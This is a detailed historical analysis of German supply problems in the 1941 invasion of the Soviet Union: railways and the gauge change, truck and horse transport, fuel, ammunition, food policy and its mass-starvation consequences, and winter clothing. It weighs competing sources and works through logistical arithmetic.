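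According to Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR’s railway system*, Field Marshal von Bock needed 30 trains a day in the central sector to build up stocks for an attack on Moscow and got 18 at best. That is below the 29 in Halder's September figures, but it appears to refer to an earlier date, because the passage describes the weeks before Hitler turned part of the army group south. In both accounts, for much of the summer Bock received too little to build up stocks.

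In 1940 the Soviet military rated the capacity of the lines between the old and new borders at 444 train pairs a day, according to *Military Thought (USSR): Transportation in the Great Patriotic War* (1978), the CIA's translation of a 1963 article that three Soviet colonels wrote for a secret journal. That figure covers the whole frontier and was probably optimistic, since the main line to Minsk could take only 30 trains a day in early 1941. Even so, the Germans in September were receiving only about one train for every seven or eight that the Soviets thought the lines could carry.

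### What the Soviets destroyed and took away

Sources differ on how much damage the retreating Soviets did. Feldgrau reports that they destroyed nearly every bridge the Germans needed, while Weapons and Warfare describes the main line from Warsaw to Moscow as undamaged. The Soviet colonels wrote that demolition near the border was "most inadequate" because many lines had no railway troops and nobody had prepared the materials. They believed demolition never became important enough in 1941 to slow the German advance.

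The colonels' judgement deserves weight because they had little reason to play down a Soviet success in a secret journal. But they were asking whether demolition slowed the armies, which were moving by road. Damage that hardly delayed a panzer division could still mean fewer trains behind it for months.

The Soviets had machines for tearing up track, but they did most of their damage by wrecking engine depots. *The Influence of Railways* estimates that the loss of one depot made about 100 km of line unusable. A work gang could move a rail in minutes, but it could not replace a depot's pumps, water tanks, repair machinery and sheds as quickly. Near the border the Soviets had less to destroy, because they had removed the marshalling yards and large workshops before the war to keep an invader from using them. The Germans therefore lacked these facilities even where the track was intact.

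Soviet railwaymen also saved most of their engines. They lost about 2,000, many of them already out of order, from a fleet that had numbered 24,200 in 1938. *The Influence of Railways* also gives the loss as 15 per cent of the country's engine power, which does not quite match, but both figures are well below the 40 per cent of the network that the Germans captured. Few trains were caught in the great encirclements, even though whole armies were. At Odessa the railwaymen filled a floating dock with rails and engines and had it towed out to sea.

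The German high command had some reason to hope it could run the lines with captured Soviet trains. When the Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland in 1939, it took 2,000 working engines and 120,000 wagons and could run trains on the Polish gauge for some time. But on 2 August 1941 Halder put the lack of Soviet rolling stock, especially engines, first among the reasons the railways were delivering too little. The Germans had to convert the track and bring in their own engines, which depended on water stations and depots that the Soviets had wrecked.

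The Soviet Union now had more engines for fewer lines. In the summer and autumn of 1941 its railways brought 291 rifle divisions, 94 brigades and two million replacements to the front from the interior, by the colonels' count. At the same time they moved factories and millions of civilians east. But many lines near the front were jammed as early as July, and by December the country was loading only a third as many wagons a day as before the war, and trains ran at half their former speed. Stalin's government responded by replacing the railway minister. Even so, the Soviets still had a large railway system, while the Germans were trying to run a few long lines with borrowed engines.

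### The winter breakdown

German engines began to fail in large numbers when the severe cold came. Their precision-made parts froze, and there were few heated sheds to thaw or repair them in. Engines left outside overnight had to keep their fires burning, which used scarce coal, or their water would freeze. On 5 December Halder recorded that the Soviets had completely destroyed the repair shops and that German engines could not stand the cold.

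By February 1942 at least 70 per cent of the German engines were out of service, according to *The Influence of Railways*. Feldgrau puts the share at 70 to 80 per cent and adds that even of the engines prepared for winter, only a fifth were available in late 1941. Soviet engines were simpler and held up better. The Germans eventually improved their own by removing the delicate parts.

The loss of locomotives cut traffic almost in proportion. If a depot on a line carrying 24 trains a day has 24 engines and loses 70 per cent of them, only about seven trains a day can pass, however many engines the other depots have. In February 1942, eight supply trains a day ran from Brest through Minsk to Smolensk. Army Group North needed 30 trains a day in January to operate at a minimum level but received barely ten.

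The crisis also began to affect the German economy, because engines kept going east and did not come back. On 4 January 1942 Hitler signed an order that transferred responsibility for building and running the eastern railways from the army to the Transport Ministry, effective 14 January. Gercke, the armed forces' chief of transport, kept the right to decide what capacity the military needed. Relations between soldiers and railwaymen were very bad by then, and in April the Gestapo sent two of the ministry's senior operating managers to a concentration camp.

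The ministry then began to build what the engineers had left out. Its first large programme, Ostbau 1942, aimed to raise the capacity of the main lines from 24 to 36 train pairs a day. Instructions of February 1942 called for entry signals at every station and more block signals, if necessary hand-operated wooden ones. In the Kiev district the Germans prepared 69 new water towers. In the Minsk district the construction workforce reached 35,552 by September 1942, about 14 months after the central office had opened with 60 men.

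### Van Creveld and Davie

The best-known account of these events is in the historian Martin van Creveld's 1977 book on the history of military supply. *Some Thoughts on van Creveld’s “Supplying War”* (Book and Sword, 2021) summarises his general argument. In 1914, European armies could still take much of their food from the country they marched through, but their shells had to come by rail, and by 1941 so did their fuel and spare parts. Since railways are slow to build and easy to wreck, an army that depends on them runs into difficulty as it advances into enemy territory.

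Trucks could not make up the difference. Weapons and Warfare cites an estimate that in 1939 it would have taken 1,600 trucks to replace one double-track line. In *Russian roulette*, van Creveld (2023) traces part of the weakness to Hitler, who loved cars and wanted quick, visible results, but lacked the patience for the long-term work that a properly balanced motorised army would have needed.

Van Creveld concludes that in 1941 the railheads fell too far behind the armies, mainly because of the change of gauge. Davie (2024) disputes this in *A Response to ‘Russia’s Iron Horse and its Logistic Limitation’*, replying that the Germans had converted 16,000 km of track and were unloading at Orsha by August. He argues that the lines reached far enough but carried too little, because nobody had repaired the signals and engine depots, and the campaign went on much longer than the Germans had expected.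 Davie also wrote *The Influence of Railways*, so the two articles amount to one argument.

Van Creveld's explanation fits July best. The Germans had captured few Soviet trains, goods piled up where the gauge changed, and only 30 to 40 trains a day arrived. Arrivals then rose to 59 a day as the German gauge was extended to Smolensk, as expected if the gauge had been limiting them. But the army also began to unload its trains more promptly in August, and the timing alone cannot separate the two causes. Feldgrau agrees with van Creveld on the later fighting and attributes the failure before Moscow mainly to the slow extension of the German gauge east of Smolensk.

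Davie has the stronger case from September onwards. German-gauge trains were running to Smolensk, yet total arrivals were still below the planned 72. Traffic collapsed in the winter although the gauge had not changed, and recovered after the Transport Ministry put up signals, water towers and engine sheds. An average of 47.5 train pairs a day crossed into the occupied territories in the last four weeks of 1941, and 108 in 1942. Better weather and further track conversion also contributed.

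Davie's argument is weaker where *The Influence of Railways* compares the length of converted track with the 1,070 km from the border to Moscow and concludes that there was enough to support the advance. A total of 4,414 km spread over Army Group Centre's rear does not show that a converted line reached the front. The dated maps are much better evidence, and they end at Smolensk, about 400 km from Moscow. Over that remaining distance, the position of the railhead mattered a great deal, regardless of how much the line behind it could carry.

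The labour needed to convert the track also suggests that the gauge was a relatively small obstacle. At Halder's rate of ten man-days per kilometre, converting 16,148 km would have taken about 3,400 men for the 48 days up to 8 August. Even if points, bridges and bad conditions had tripled the work, some 10,000 men could have done it. The Otto Programme had employed about 30,000 on the Polish lines before the invasion, and rebuilding the Minsk district alone later took more than 35,000. If Soviet track had been 1,435 mm wide, the Germans would have saved this labour and avoided transferring loads in the first weeks, but their engines would still have arrived at depots without water, sheds or tools. The engineers reached Orsha so quickly partly because they had left depot repairs for later.

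## Trucks and horses beyond the railhead

Beyond the railhead, supplies travelled by road. On favourable assumptions, the heavy truck columns could supply the whole army at distances of up to about 280 km, but bad roads and breakdowns soon shortened their range. By mid-November the army had lost 30 per cent of its vehicles in the east, and another 55 per cent needed repair. Most divisions marched on foot and relied on thousands of horses, which ate tonnes of fodder every day and died in large numbers in the winter. The panzer groups repeatedly had to wait for these divisions to catch up.

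### The range of a truck fleet

A fleet's daily deliveries depend on how much it can carry, how far each truck drives loaded in a day, and how far away the troops are:

tonnes delivered per day = capacity × loaded km per day ÷ distance

A truck that drives 150 km loaded one day and returns empty the next makes one delivery every two days, so a fleet of such trucks delivers half its capacity each day.

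The planned capacity of 60,000 tonnes and output of nine million tonne-kilometres a day work out at 150 loaded km a day for each truck. With a need of about 32,000 tonnes a day, the greatest distance at which the trucks could meet it in full was:

60,000 × 150 ÷ 32,000 = 281 km

*The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* rounds this up to 300 km. Over the planned 400 km from Minsk to the fighting around Smolensk, the same trucks deliver 22,500 tonnes a day, or 70 per cent of the need. If 22 per cent of the trucks are also lost, deliveries fall to about 17,500 tonnes a day, or 55 per cent of the need.

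| Distance from depot | Full fleet (tonnes a day) | With 22 per cent of trucks lost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 60,000 | 46,800 |
| 281 km | 32,000 | 25,000 |
| 400 km | 22,500 | 17,550 |
| 500 km | 18,000 | 14,040 |

The right-hand column is an illustration, because the 22 per cent loss that Halder recorded in September was for all the army's cars and trucks in the east. Losses among the long-distance trucks may have been higher or lower than that average. At three tonnes each, these trucks would have numbered about 20,000, some 4 per cent of the half million vehicles that Halder counted at the start.

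WW2 Clash credits the trucks with 20,000 tonnes a day behind each army group, or 60,000 in total. That is their entire carrying capacity, which they could deliver every day only if the depots were no more than 150 km away. Halder simplified in a similar way on 7 August, when he noted that heavy trucks could bridge the 400 km from the railheads to Leningrad, Moscow and Poltava. The trucks could drive that far, but even without losses they would have brought less than three quarters of what the army needed.

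The weakest assumption is that trucks covered 150 loaded km a day, which means driving 300 km including the return trip. That takes ten hours at 30 km/h, which is possible on a good road with time left to load and unload, but twenty hours at 15 km/h. In 1942 the Red Army counted on about half that distance. According to *The Logistics of the Combined-Arms Army*, a Soviet army's trucks could make one and a half round trips a day over 50 km, which is 150 km of driving. If German trucks had managed only that, their range at full supply would have been 140 km, and they would have delivered 11,250 tonnes a day at 400 km.

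Later in the war the Red Army planned its offensives around this short range. Before an attack, it stockpiled about three quarters of the supplies it expected to use, placing them within some 15 km of the front. After a breakthrough, the divisions lived largely on what they carried, and the army expected to advance a little over 150 km before the railway had to catch up. The German plan for 1941 relied on trucks to support a major battle at more than twice that distance from the depots.

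In late July the railways were the tighter constraint, because they delivered less than a full truck fleet could carry forward. By September they were delivering up to 26,500 tonnes a day, but a truck fleet that had lost 22 per cent of its capacity could carry that much only about 265 km. Moscow was some 400 km from the railhead at Smolensk, so the trucks had become the tighter constraint for any long advance.

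### Fuel for the trucks

The fuel for the trucks' own round trips took up part of every load. Suppose a truck with a three-tonne load burns 35 litres per 100 km. It needs 280 litres to deliver the load over 400 km and return. That fuel weighs about 210 kg, or 7 per cent of the load. If mud or sand doubles the truck's consumption, the share rises to 14 per cent.

The fleet's total fuel consumption hardly changes with the distance, because the trucks drive 300 km a day regardless. Twenty thousand of them would burn about 2,100 cubic metres a day. By Halder's measure that is about five trainloads, at a time when 30 to 40 trains of all kinds were arriving.

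Even so, time on the road reduced deliveries far more than the trucks' own fuel use did. When the distance grows from 281 to 400 km, daily deliveries fall by 9,500 tonnes because each trip takes longer. The trucks burn about 1,600 tonnes of fuel a day at either distance.

### Breakdowns and repairs

The number of working transport vehicles fell by 25 to 30 per cent in the first month, according to Megargee. In dry weather, dust from the unpaved roads got into engines and wore them out, and the ruts broke springs and axles. After rain, the trucks ground along in low gear until they got stuck, and tracked vehicles had to haul them out. The U.S. Army's *Terrain Factors in the Russian Campaign* (1951), which former German generals wrote, includes a photograph of one half-track pulling three other vehicles.

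The army's mixture of vehicles slowed repairs. Besides its own trucks and requisitioned civilian ones, it used many captured vehicles, especially French ones. Workshops needed different parts for each make, and these came on the same overloaded trains as everything else. Spare parts and time to fit them did reduce the share of tanks awaiting repair, from 30 per cent in early August to 23 per cent in early September, but the share beyond use rose from 20 to 30 per cent over the same period.

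According to the U.S. Army's 1955 study of the campaign, the number of working trucks, including repaired ones, had fallen by early September to 77.65 per cent of establishment (the number the units should have had). Prime movers, the tractors that pulled guns and heavy equipment, were down to 67.9 per cent. The workshops were making only emergency repairs, and the German army expected to lose the vehicles for good after another 320 to 400 km, so trucks repaired at Smolensk would begin to fail permanently as it approached Moscow. The Second Panzer Group, which had turned south towards Kiev, had to drive about 640 km before it even rejoined Army Group Centre.

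According to the CIA article, Halder's entry for 11 September recorded cars and trucks down 22 per cent, tractors down more than 30 per cent and tanks down 40 per cent. The truck and tractor figures closely match those in the U.S. Army study, probably because both come from the same German return, so they do not independently confirm each other. The tank figures do not match. A week earlier the army high command had listed 47 per cent of tanks as available, 23 per cent as under repair and 30 per cent as disabled. Halder's 40 per cent falls between the 30 per cent disabled and the 53 per cent out of action for any reason.

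The army had lost 25 to 30 per cent of its transport vehicles by late July, but only 22 per cent by September. The July figure probably includes vehicles waiting for repair, some of which later returned to service.

On 18 November Halder recorded that, of 500,000 cars and trucks, 30 per cent (about 150,000) had gone and a further 55 per cent (275,000) needed repair, leaving 15 per cent (75,000) in good order. Megargee puts the starting number at 600,000, which would raise each of these counts by a fifth. The two totals may cover different things, since "vehicles" can include cars and motorcycles. Panzerworld's *Horses in the German Army* lists 124,308 trucks, 73,550 cars and 105,426 motorcycles for the German army, so only about two in five of these vehicles were trucks.

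A vehicle that needed repair could often still be driven. Army Group Centre had begun its last attack on Moscow three days before Halder wrote this entry, which it could not have done with 85 per cent of its vehicles immobile. The figures are better evidence of how little further the fleet could go than of how much it was carrying that week.

Every truck fleet has some vehicles off the road, but the German plan for 1941 left almost no margin for such ordinary losses or for the routine diversion of trucks to other work. The Soviet 38th Army faced both in the summer and autumn of 1942, even though it was holding a quiet sector with well-kept roads. Only 110 of the 145 trucks in its transport battalion were available, and by October it was using most of those to collect potatoes, move the harvest and deliver ammunition, which left 20 to 25 to bring rations to the whole army.

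The Germans also diverted trucks from their main task. Van Creveld describes divisions sending trucks back to Germany to fetch supplies. He also records that Army Group Centre lost 5,000 tonnes of truck capacity to Army Group South just as it was about to attack Moscow. If the three army groups had started with equal shares, that was a quarter of Army Group Centre's long-distance capacity.

Halder wanted all newly built trucks and tanks to go to the eastern front as replacements rather than to new divisions. Even if Hitler had agreed at once, the vehicles would have taken three to four weeks to arrive. On 8 December the army high command ordered its commanders to take motor vehicles from some infantry divisions and put all motorised supply units under central control.

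American analysts who studied the campaign in early 1942 missed most of this. They estimated that in the worst period the Germans had needed 10,683 five-ton trucks to make up for the railways, only 62 per cent of the trucks available. They assumed that the Germans had replaced vehicles as they lost them.

### The horses of an infantry division

Of the 139 divisions that invaded, 107 were marching divisions, according to Cambridge University Press's blog. A standard infantry division had about 5,300 horses, 1,100 horse-drawn vehicles, 950 motor vehicles and 430 motorcycles, according to a 1946 US intelligence bulletin republished by Lone Sentry. At that rate, 107 divisions would have needed about 567,000 horses, which fits well with the total of 625,000 for the whole invasion force. The World War II Multimedia Database's *German Pack Horses Strain To Pull A Wagon Through Mud* puts the total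 at 700,000.

The horses pulled most of the division's guns and its ammunition wagons, field kitchens and baggage. A light field howitzer needed a team of six. When a harnessed horse died, the whole team had to stop, Perry notes in an article for the Warfare History Network.

Perry puts a division's fodder at 53 tons a day. If those are American tons, that is 48 tonnes, or about 9 kg for each of 5,300 horses. American analysts in 1942 estimated 38 tons, but they guessed the number of horses from an assumed 800 or so wagons. At Perry's rate, 625,000 horses would have eaten about 5,600 tonnes a day, enough to fill twelve or thirteen German trains. In late July that would have been about a third of all the trains arriving, so the army had to find most of its fodder locally.

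Perry writes that in one summer month of 1941 the Germans took 112 tons of oats and 768 tons of hay from Soviet farms. This cannot be the total for the whole army, whose horses would have eaten it in less than four hours. If a single division took it, it would have fed that division's horses for a little over half the month. It was mostly hay, and the oats would have come to roughly 600 grams a day for each horse, far too little for an animal pulling a heavy load. Fodder was so scarce that the army put hungry soldiers on trial for eating the horses' oats.

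Horse-drawn transport has a much shorter range than trucks. According to Perry, German plans in the First World War limited it to about 40 km from a railhead, because beyond that distance fodder began to take up more space than weapons and ammunition. In the Second World War, some infantry operated 145 km from the nearest railhead.

Applied to wagons, the truck formula shows why the older limit made sense. Suppose a wagon carries 750 kg and covers 30 km a day, half of it loaded. A division needed an average of 240 tonnes a day, and moving that much over 40 km would take about 850 wagons. The division had 1,100 horse-drawn vehicles for all purposes. Over 145 km, it would need about 3,100 wagons for supply alone. Trucks therefore had to cover most of the distance for the marching divisions as well, even though the panzer groups had first claim on them.

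### Horse losses and the panje wagon

The horses were wearing out in the first month, and the army did not have enough replacements. In the summer they suffered from choking dust, mosquitoes and deep, hard ruts in the roads, according to the World War II Multimedia Database. In cold and wet weather, horses that had sweated in harness caught colds and pneumonia. The mud of October made every load heavier, and the frost that followed killed horses already weakened by months of hard work.

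Army Group Centre was losing about 1,000 horses a day in the winter, according to *German Soldier with His Horse in the Winter of 1941/42* (2019), a captioned photograph on a history blog. The World War II Multimedia Database gives the same number as the average for the whole German army over the entire war. Both figures can be right only if this one army group's winter losses were far above the usual rate, which is plausible. But neither page is a strong source, and a well-known number may be attached to the wrong period in one of them.

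A division rarely had more than 150 horses in reserve. If the 1,000 losses a day were spread evenly over 50 divisions, each lost 20 a day and used up its reserve in about a week. The veterinary hospitals could not return enough animals to service. Each was meant to treat 500 to 550 horses, but some had to take in 2,000 to 3,000 at a time.

Replacement horses from Germany would have needed trains that the army could not spare. If a wagon held eight horses, a German train of 45 wagons could carry about 360, so replacing 1,000 a day would have taken nearly three trains daily. In February 1942 only eight supply trains a day ran to Smolensk.

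The army took horses from Soviet peasants instead, along with their panje wagons, light wooden carts that small local horses could pull. These horses withstood the winter much better than German ones. *Terrain Factors* calls the cart the "mainstay of German transportation in the East" in a picture caption. But a panje horse was too small to pull heavy guns, and a light cart carried less than an army wagon, so a division needed more carts and drivers to move the same load. The peasants also lost the animals they used to work the land, which the army was counting on for much of its food.

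In 1943 the army made the change official by cutting the motor vehicles of an infantry division on the eastern front from about 950 to 400 and raising the number of horses from 5,300 to 6,300. The 1946 bulletin attributes this to the difficulty of supplying and maintaining motor vehicles over such distances.

### Tanks waiting for infantry

The infantry marched fast. Heinrich Haape, a doctor with the 6th Infantry Division in Army Group Centre, worked out with his colleagues that they had covered 600 miles in five weeks, according to an account quoted by World War II Today. That is about 28 km a day, including any days of rest or fighting. Marcks's 1940 plan had allowed the infantry three weeks for the first 400 km, or 19 km a day. The columns took frequent breaks for the sake of the horses, not the men, according to the World War II Multimedia Database.

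The panzer groups were faster still. Army Group Centre's leading troops had advanced up to 460 km by the first days of July, or about 38 km a day. Infantry marching at Haape's pace would have covered some 340 km in the same twelve days, leaving it 120 km behind, more than four days' march. The true gap was probably wider, because Haape counted distance along the winding roads the men walked.

The gap mattered most when the panzer groups had surrounded a Soviet force. The divisions that closed the ring had to keep the trapped troops in and hold off relief from outside. Tanks are poorly suited to guarding long stretches of forest, especially at night, and a panzer division had relatively few infantrymen. Suppose a pocket is 100 km across and 15 fast divisions hold the eastern half of its edge, about 157 km. Each has more than 10 km to guard, or 21 km if half of them face outwards. Soviet soldiers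 could slip through this thin line in small groups, and sometimes whole units broke out.

Only the marching infantry could close the gaps in the encirclements, so if the panzer groups left before it arrived, more of the trapped troops would escape. A shortage of motor vehicles, aircraft and fuel reserves forced the panzer divisions to halt "time and again" to let the infantry catch up, according to the U.S. Army's 1955 study.

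The infantry also delayed the panzer groups' supply trucks, since both used the few good roads. By van Creveld's account, the Second Panzer Group needed supplies by air as early as 25 June because of these delays.

Using trucks to carry the infantry forward would have left fewer to carry the army's fuel and ammunition. At 20 men to a truck, a division of 16,000 men would have filled 800 trucks, about 4 per cent of the long-distance fleet, and its horses and most of its guns would still have had to follow by road. Five such divisions would have taken a fifth of the fleet.

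*Terrain Factors*, written by German generals, argues that distance would have forced long pauses even without Soviet resistance. It points out that in France in 1940, over much shorter distances, the army halted for about ten days on the Somme, which gave the French a chance to reorganise. The generals were writing with hindsight, but the truck figures support their argument. *Terrain Factors* puts the gap between the Dvina and the Dnepr near Orsha about 480 km from the starting line on the river Bug, 200 km beyond the range at which the trucks could supply the whole army. Even if every infantry division had kept pace with the tanks, the advance would have had to slow down or stop there until trains could fill new depots.

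## Fuel, ammunition, food and winter clothing

In September 1941 an average of 59 supply trains a day reached the German armies in the Soviet Union, most of them carrying fuel and ammunition. The army would have needed perhaps 20 more trains a day if it had not taken food and fodder from the occupied land, under a policy that killed millions of Soviet prisoners and civilians. Winter clothing had the lowest priority, and in mid-December, in severe cold, Army Group Centre had issued less than a third of its stock.

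### Germany's oil

Germany produced little crude oil. In the 1930s it built plants that made petrol from coal, and it imported or stockpiled the rest. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXI-48*, a review of work by the historian Anand Toprani, describes how this forced Germany to plan for war in short bursts. Its victories in the west then made the position worse, because the conquered countries had also depended on imported oil and the British blockade now cut them off. *Oil & War* (Goralski and Freeburg, 1987) estimates that Germany, its allies and the lands it first conquered used 575,000 barrels a day in 1938. They imported about 60 per cent of that, mostly from the Americas.

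The German government saved what fuel it could by halting motorway construction, converting cars and trucks to burn gas made from wood or charcoal, and moving freight from trucks to canals and railways. However, the shift to rail tied up trains.

Romania was Hitler's main source of oil, according to Hayward's *Too Little, Too Late* (2000). The Nelson Evening Mail's *Rumanian Oil*, a report from Bucharest in December 1940, put the deliveries promised for 1941 at three million tons. Military Review's *How Romania propelled the German army* puts the petrol supplied that year at 1.32 million tonnes. The two figures are compatible because the promise covered all kinds of oil, not just petrol. According to *German Oil Production*, which draws on the questioning of a head of the German fuel industry, most Romanian and Hungarian oil products went straight to the forces in the east.

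The Soviet Union had also been a supplier. It had agreed to send 637,000 barrels in April 1941 alone, and the invasion ended these deliveries.

Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption* shows how far Germany drew down its stocks in 1941:

| Thousand tons | Stock, end of 1940 | Supply in 1941 | Use in 1941 | Stock, end of 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation fuel | 613 | 910 | 1,274 | 254 |
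| Motor petrol | 599 | 2,284 | 2,504 | 379 |
| Diesel | 296 | 1,726 | 1,856 | 164 |

The supply column, which the source labels "production", must include imports, because the stocks balance almost exactly. The three stocks together fell by nearly half, and the petrol left at the end of the year would have lasted 55 days at the 1941 rate of use.

General Thomas had warned in January that there was fuel for only about two months of combat. The army was still fighting after five months, partly because the Romanian refineries and the plants that made fuel from coal kept producing. At the end of the year Germany had more than 1,100 trainloads of motor petrol, at the 335 tonnes a train that Halder's figures imply. Much of it was probably committed elsewhere in Europe, but the size of the stock shows that Germany was short of transport as well as oil.

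Even if the army had at first received all the fuel it wanted, Germany's oil supply could not have sustained those deliveries for long. In late September the army asked for 30 trains of fuel a day, or about 300,000 tonnes a month. Germany's whole supply of motor petrol and diesel averaged 334,000 tonnes a month. That total may omit some Romanian deliveries, and the request may have included some aviation fuel, but giving the army nine tenths of the supply would have left very little for industry, farms and the forces elsewhere.

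### Fuel at the front

On 26 September, six days before the offensive against Moscow opened, Halder complained that the three army groups would get only 26 fuel trains a day when they needed 30. A shortfall of four trains, or about 1,340 tonnes a day, would add up over a week to almost a full day's fuel for the whole front.

On 9 October the army's quartermaster reported again on the fuel position. According to Goralski and Freeburg, the army's vehicles were 24,000 barrels short of the minimum needed to fill them, or about nine trainloads, and the army was due to receive 720,000 barrels that month. This was only nine trains a day, a third of Halder's September figure. The October total may have left out some traffic that Halder counted, or the high command may have cut the allotment once the offensive began. Halder's note is the better evidence for September because he wrote it at the time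 and compared expected deliveries with the need.

Panzer units burned twice as much petrol in the Soviet Union as the planners had estimated. Goralski and Freeburg attribute this to the ground, which forced tanks to zigzag. Sand and mud also kept vehicles in low gear, where the engine turns more often for every kilometre. These effects multiply, so if detours add 40 per cent to the distance and sand and mud add 45 per cent to the fuel burned per kilometre, consumption roughly doubles (1.4 × 1.45 = 2.03).

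Engines also used more lubricating oil, because dust was wearing them out and worn engines burn more oil. On 11 August Halder noted that lubricant consumption, normally 2 per cent of fuel consumption, had risen to 5 per cent.

The army had hoped to capture fuel, but Soviet petrol had a very low octane rating, meaning that it tended to ignite too early in the cylinder. This makes an engine knock, which reduces its power and can damage it. German vehicles could use Soviet petrol only after it was mixed with benzol, a high-octane liquid made from coal. Germany had stocks of benzol, but units at the front did not receive it regularly, and it had to travel on the same trains as all other supplies.

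The newer Soviet tanks, the T-34 and the KV, ran on diesel, which German tanks could not use because they had petrol engines. Most of the Soviet tanks in service in June 1941 were older light models that ran on petrol, so Goralski and Freeburg go too far in saying that virtually all Soviet tanks used diesel.

Captured oilfields helped no more than captured fuel. A detachment of about 50 oil specialists reached the fields of eastern Galicia two days after the invasion began and found the wells and the refinery badly damaged. The Caucasus produced about 90 per cent of Soviet oil, but the Germans did not get there in 1941. Its oil would not have helped them quickly anyway. Hayward cites a report of March 1941 by General von Hanneken, of the armed forces' economic office, who warned that even if the Germans captured the fields intact, only 10,000 tons a month could travel overland to Germany.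 That is about one trainload a day. The rest would have had to go by sea, past the Soviet Black Sea Fleet and the British in the Mediterranean, because the Danube tankers were already fully occupied with Romanian oil.

The Romanian wells were also in danger. On 13 July six Soviet bombers hit three refineries at Ploesti, destroying 11 storage tanks and a dozen loaded rail tank wagons. Germany kept about 50,000 air force personnel in Romania to protect the oil.

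Aircraft could carry supplies past the broken railways, but only in small amounts. The German high command announced in November that the air force had flown 40,000 tons to the troops in the first four months. That is about 330 tons a day, or roughly the load of one fuel train. The air force was also short of fuel, and as early as 5 July General von Richthofen had to cut back the missions of his air corps, which supported the panzer groups.

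### Ammunition

Halder noted on 16 August that the armies had used 340 trainloads of ammunition in the previous fifteen days, or almost 23 a day. If each train carried 335 tonnes, they used about 7,600 tonnes a day, an average of 54 tonnes for each of the 141 divisions he had counted at the start. The true weight may have been higher, because the 335-tonne figure is for fuel trains and the standard military train carried 450 tonnes.

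If all 54 tonnes had gone to the three dozen light howitzers of an infantry division, and a packed round weighed 20 kg, each howitzer would have fired 75 rounds a day for two weeks. In practice the heavier guns, mortars and machine guns took a large share.

At the end of July, only 30 to 40 trains of all kinds were arriving each day. Ammunition alone would have filled more than half of them, so the troops must also have been using up stocks that the army needed for its next advance.

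Much of the front was on the defensive in early August, and armies often fire more when they stand still. Once the front settles, batteries are in position day and night instead of spending most of their hours on the road, unable to fire. Defenders also have to fire whenever and wherever the enemy attacks, and often at places where troops might be gathering for the next assault. The German divisions held sectors too wide for their infantry, so the guns had to cover the gaps.

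German planners had allowed for a three-week pause to fill the depots. Stationary trucks and tanks burn little fuel, but a division under attack may fire more shells than it did while advancing, so a halt saved fewer supplies than the planners had hoped.

Ammunition needs were also hard to forecast, because how much an army fires depends largely on the enemy, while its food needs can be predicted from the number of soldiers. The American analysts of 1942 overestimated German ammunition use along the whole front for most of August 1941 by a factor of eight. Yet they put the needs of Army Group North at only 920 short tons a day. According to Halder's diary for 3 August, it was supposed to receive seven or eight ammunition trains, or about three times as much.

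The Germans could also lose track of supplies they had sent. The same entry in Halder's diary mentions that trains carrying badly needed ammunition had gone missing. He expected them to get from Warsaw to Velikiye Luki within a day once they were found.

### Food from occupied land

The American analysts allowed 33.8 short tons of food a day for 27,000 men, or about 1.1 kg each. At that rate, three million men would have eaten about 3,400 tonnes a day, enough to fill seven or eight trains. Fodder for the horses would have filled at least twelve more trains, and probably several beyond that, because hay is bulky. Goralski and Freeburg estimate that a ton of mixed hay and oats takes up 500 cubic feet, while a ton of petrol (335 gallons) takes up about 45.

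Food and fodder from home would therefore have taken about 20 trains a day, at least half of those that arrived in late July. Megargee writes that the army knew its supply service could not bring that much forward. According to Book and Sword, the army took most of its food from the countryside.

The government's second motive was to feed Germany. Hunger at home had undermined morale in the First World War, and both the army and the Food Ministry wanted to prevent this happening again. In December 1940 General Fromm, who commanded the army's reserves at home, told Halder that Germany could meet its food needs only by "swindling ourselves through 1941", according to Weapons and Warfare.

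According to the record of a meeting on 2 May 1941, before the invasion, German state secretaries concluded that Germany could continue the war only if all its armed forces were fed from Russia in the war's third year. They had no doubt that millions of people would starve if Germany took what it needed.

The economic guidelines of 23 May, which reflected the ideas of Herbert Backe, state secretary at the Food Ministry, set out how Germany would take Soviet grain. The black-earth regions of the south produced a surplus, on which the forest regions of the centre and north, including Moscow and Leningrad, depended. Germany would cut off the forest regions and take the surplus. The guidelines state that tens of millions of people would become superfluous and would die or have to move to Siberia. They rule out saving these people with grain from the south because this would reduce Europe's food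 supply.

Prisoners of war were the first to die in very large numbers. The Germans took more than three million in 1941, and about two million of them were dead by February 1942. Historians most often put the toll for the whole war at about 3.3 million of 5.7 million prisoners, although some estimates are lower. They died of hunger, cold, disease, exhaustion and abuse, and the Germans shot many as Jews or Communists. Wagner, the army's chief of supply, was directly responsible for some of these deaths. In October he cut the rations of prisoners who were not working, and at Orsha on 13 November he told the army's chiefs of staff that these prisoners had to starve.

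*Barbarossa* (Harrison, 1992) puts the number of deaths in besieged Leningrad at about a million, more than all the war dead of the British Empire and the United States together. In the worst months, more people starved to death there each month than British civilians were killed by German bombs in the entire war. Deaths in the occupied territories are harder to count. A Russian Academy of Sciences study from the 1990s put deaths there from hunger and disease at about 4.1 million over the whole war. The toll was lower than the guidelines had foreseen, partly because the occupiers never had enough men to seal off entire regions and many townspeople survived by bartering for food in the villages.

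German food policy was a means of mass killing as well as a supply measure. The lack of trains explains why the army wanted to eat local food, but not the plan to starve whole cities so that Germany could eat better, or the ration scale that left prisoners who could not work to starve. Megargee describes how military necessity and Nazi ideology fitted together, so that officers who did not consider themselves Nazis could still work towards the party's aims.

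The policy also made the war harder for Germany to win. In some places people had welcomed the German troops as liberators from Stalin, but they soon found the Germans worse. Harrison argues that Soviet soldiers, faced with a war of extermination, kept fighting when others might have retreated. The Germans had to bring in more ammunition by train for every Soviet unit that fought on.

### Winter clothing

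The army had made some provision for winter, but it is uncertain how much clothing it had ordered. It expected to win by autumn and leave a smaller force, commonly put at about 60 divisions, to occupy the country. *The Counteroffensive* adds that the planners had overlooked the items best suited to a Russian winter, such as fur parkas and felt boots.

Halder's diary entry for 2 August records work on what the CIA article calls 300,000 barracks, which would need 255 trains. At the standard load of 450 tonnes a train, that would be less than 400 kg of building material per barracks, so he probably meant housing for 300,000 men, about a tenth of the invasion force. The army may have expected the rest to go home or find shelter in towns and villages. Even this limited programme would have taken every train that reached Army Group Centre for almost nine days.

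Megargee places the winter clothing in depots in Poland in early December, while *The Counteroffensive* places it at the armies' railheads by mid-December. Some of it may have moved forward in between, or there may have been stocks in both places all along. Either way, most of the troops did not have it, because ammunition, petrol and rations had what the army called an "iron priority".

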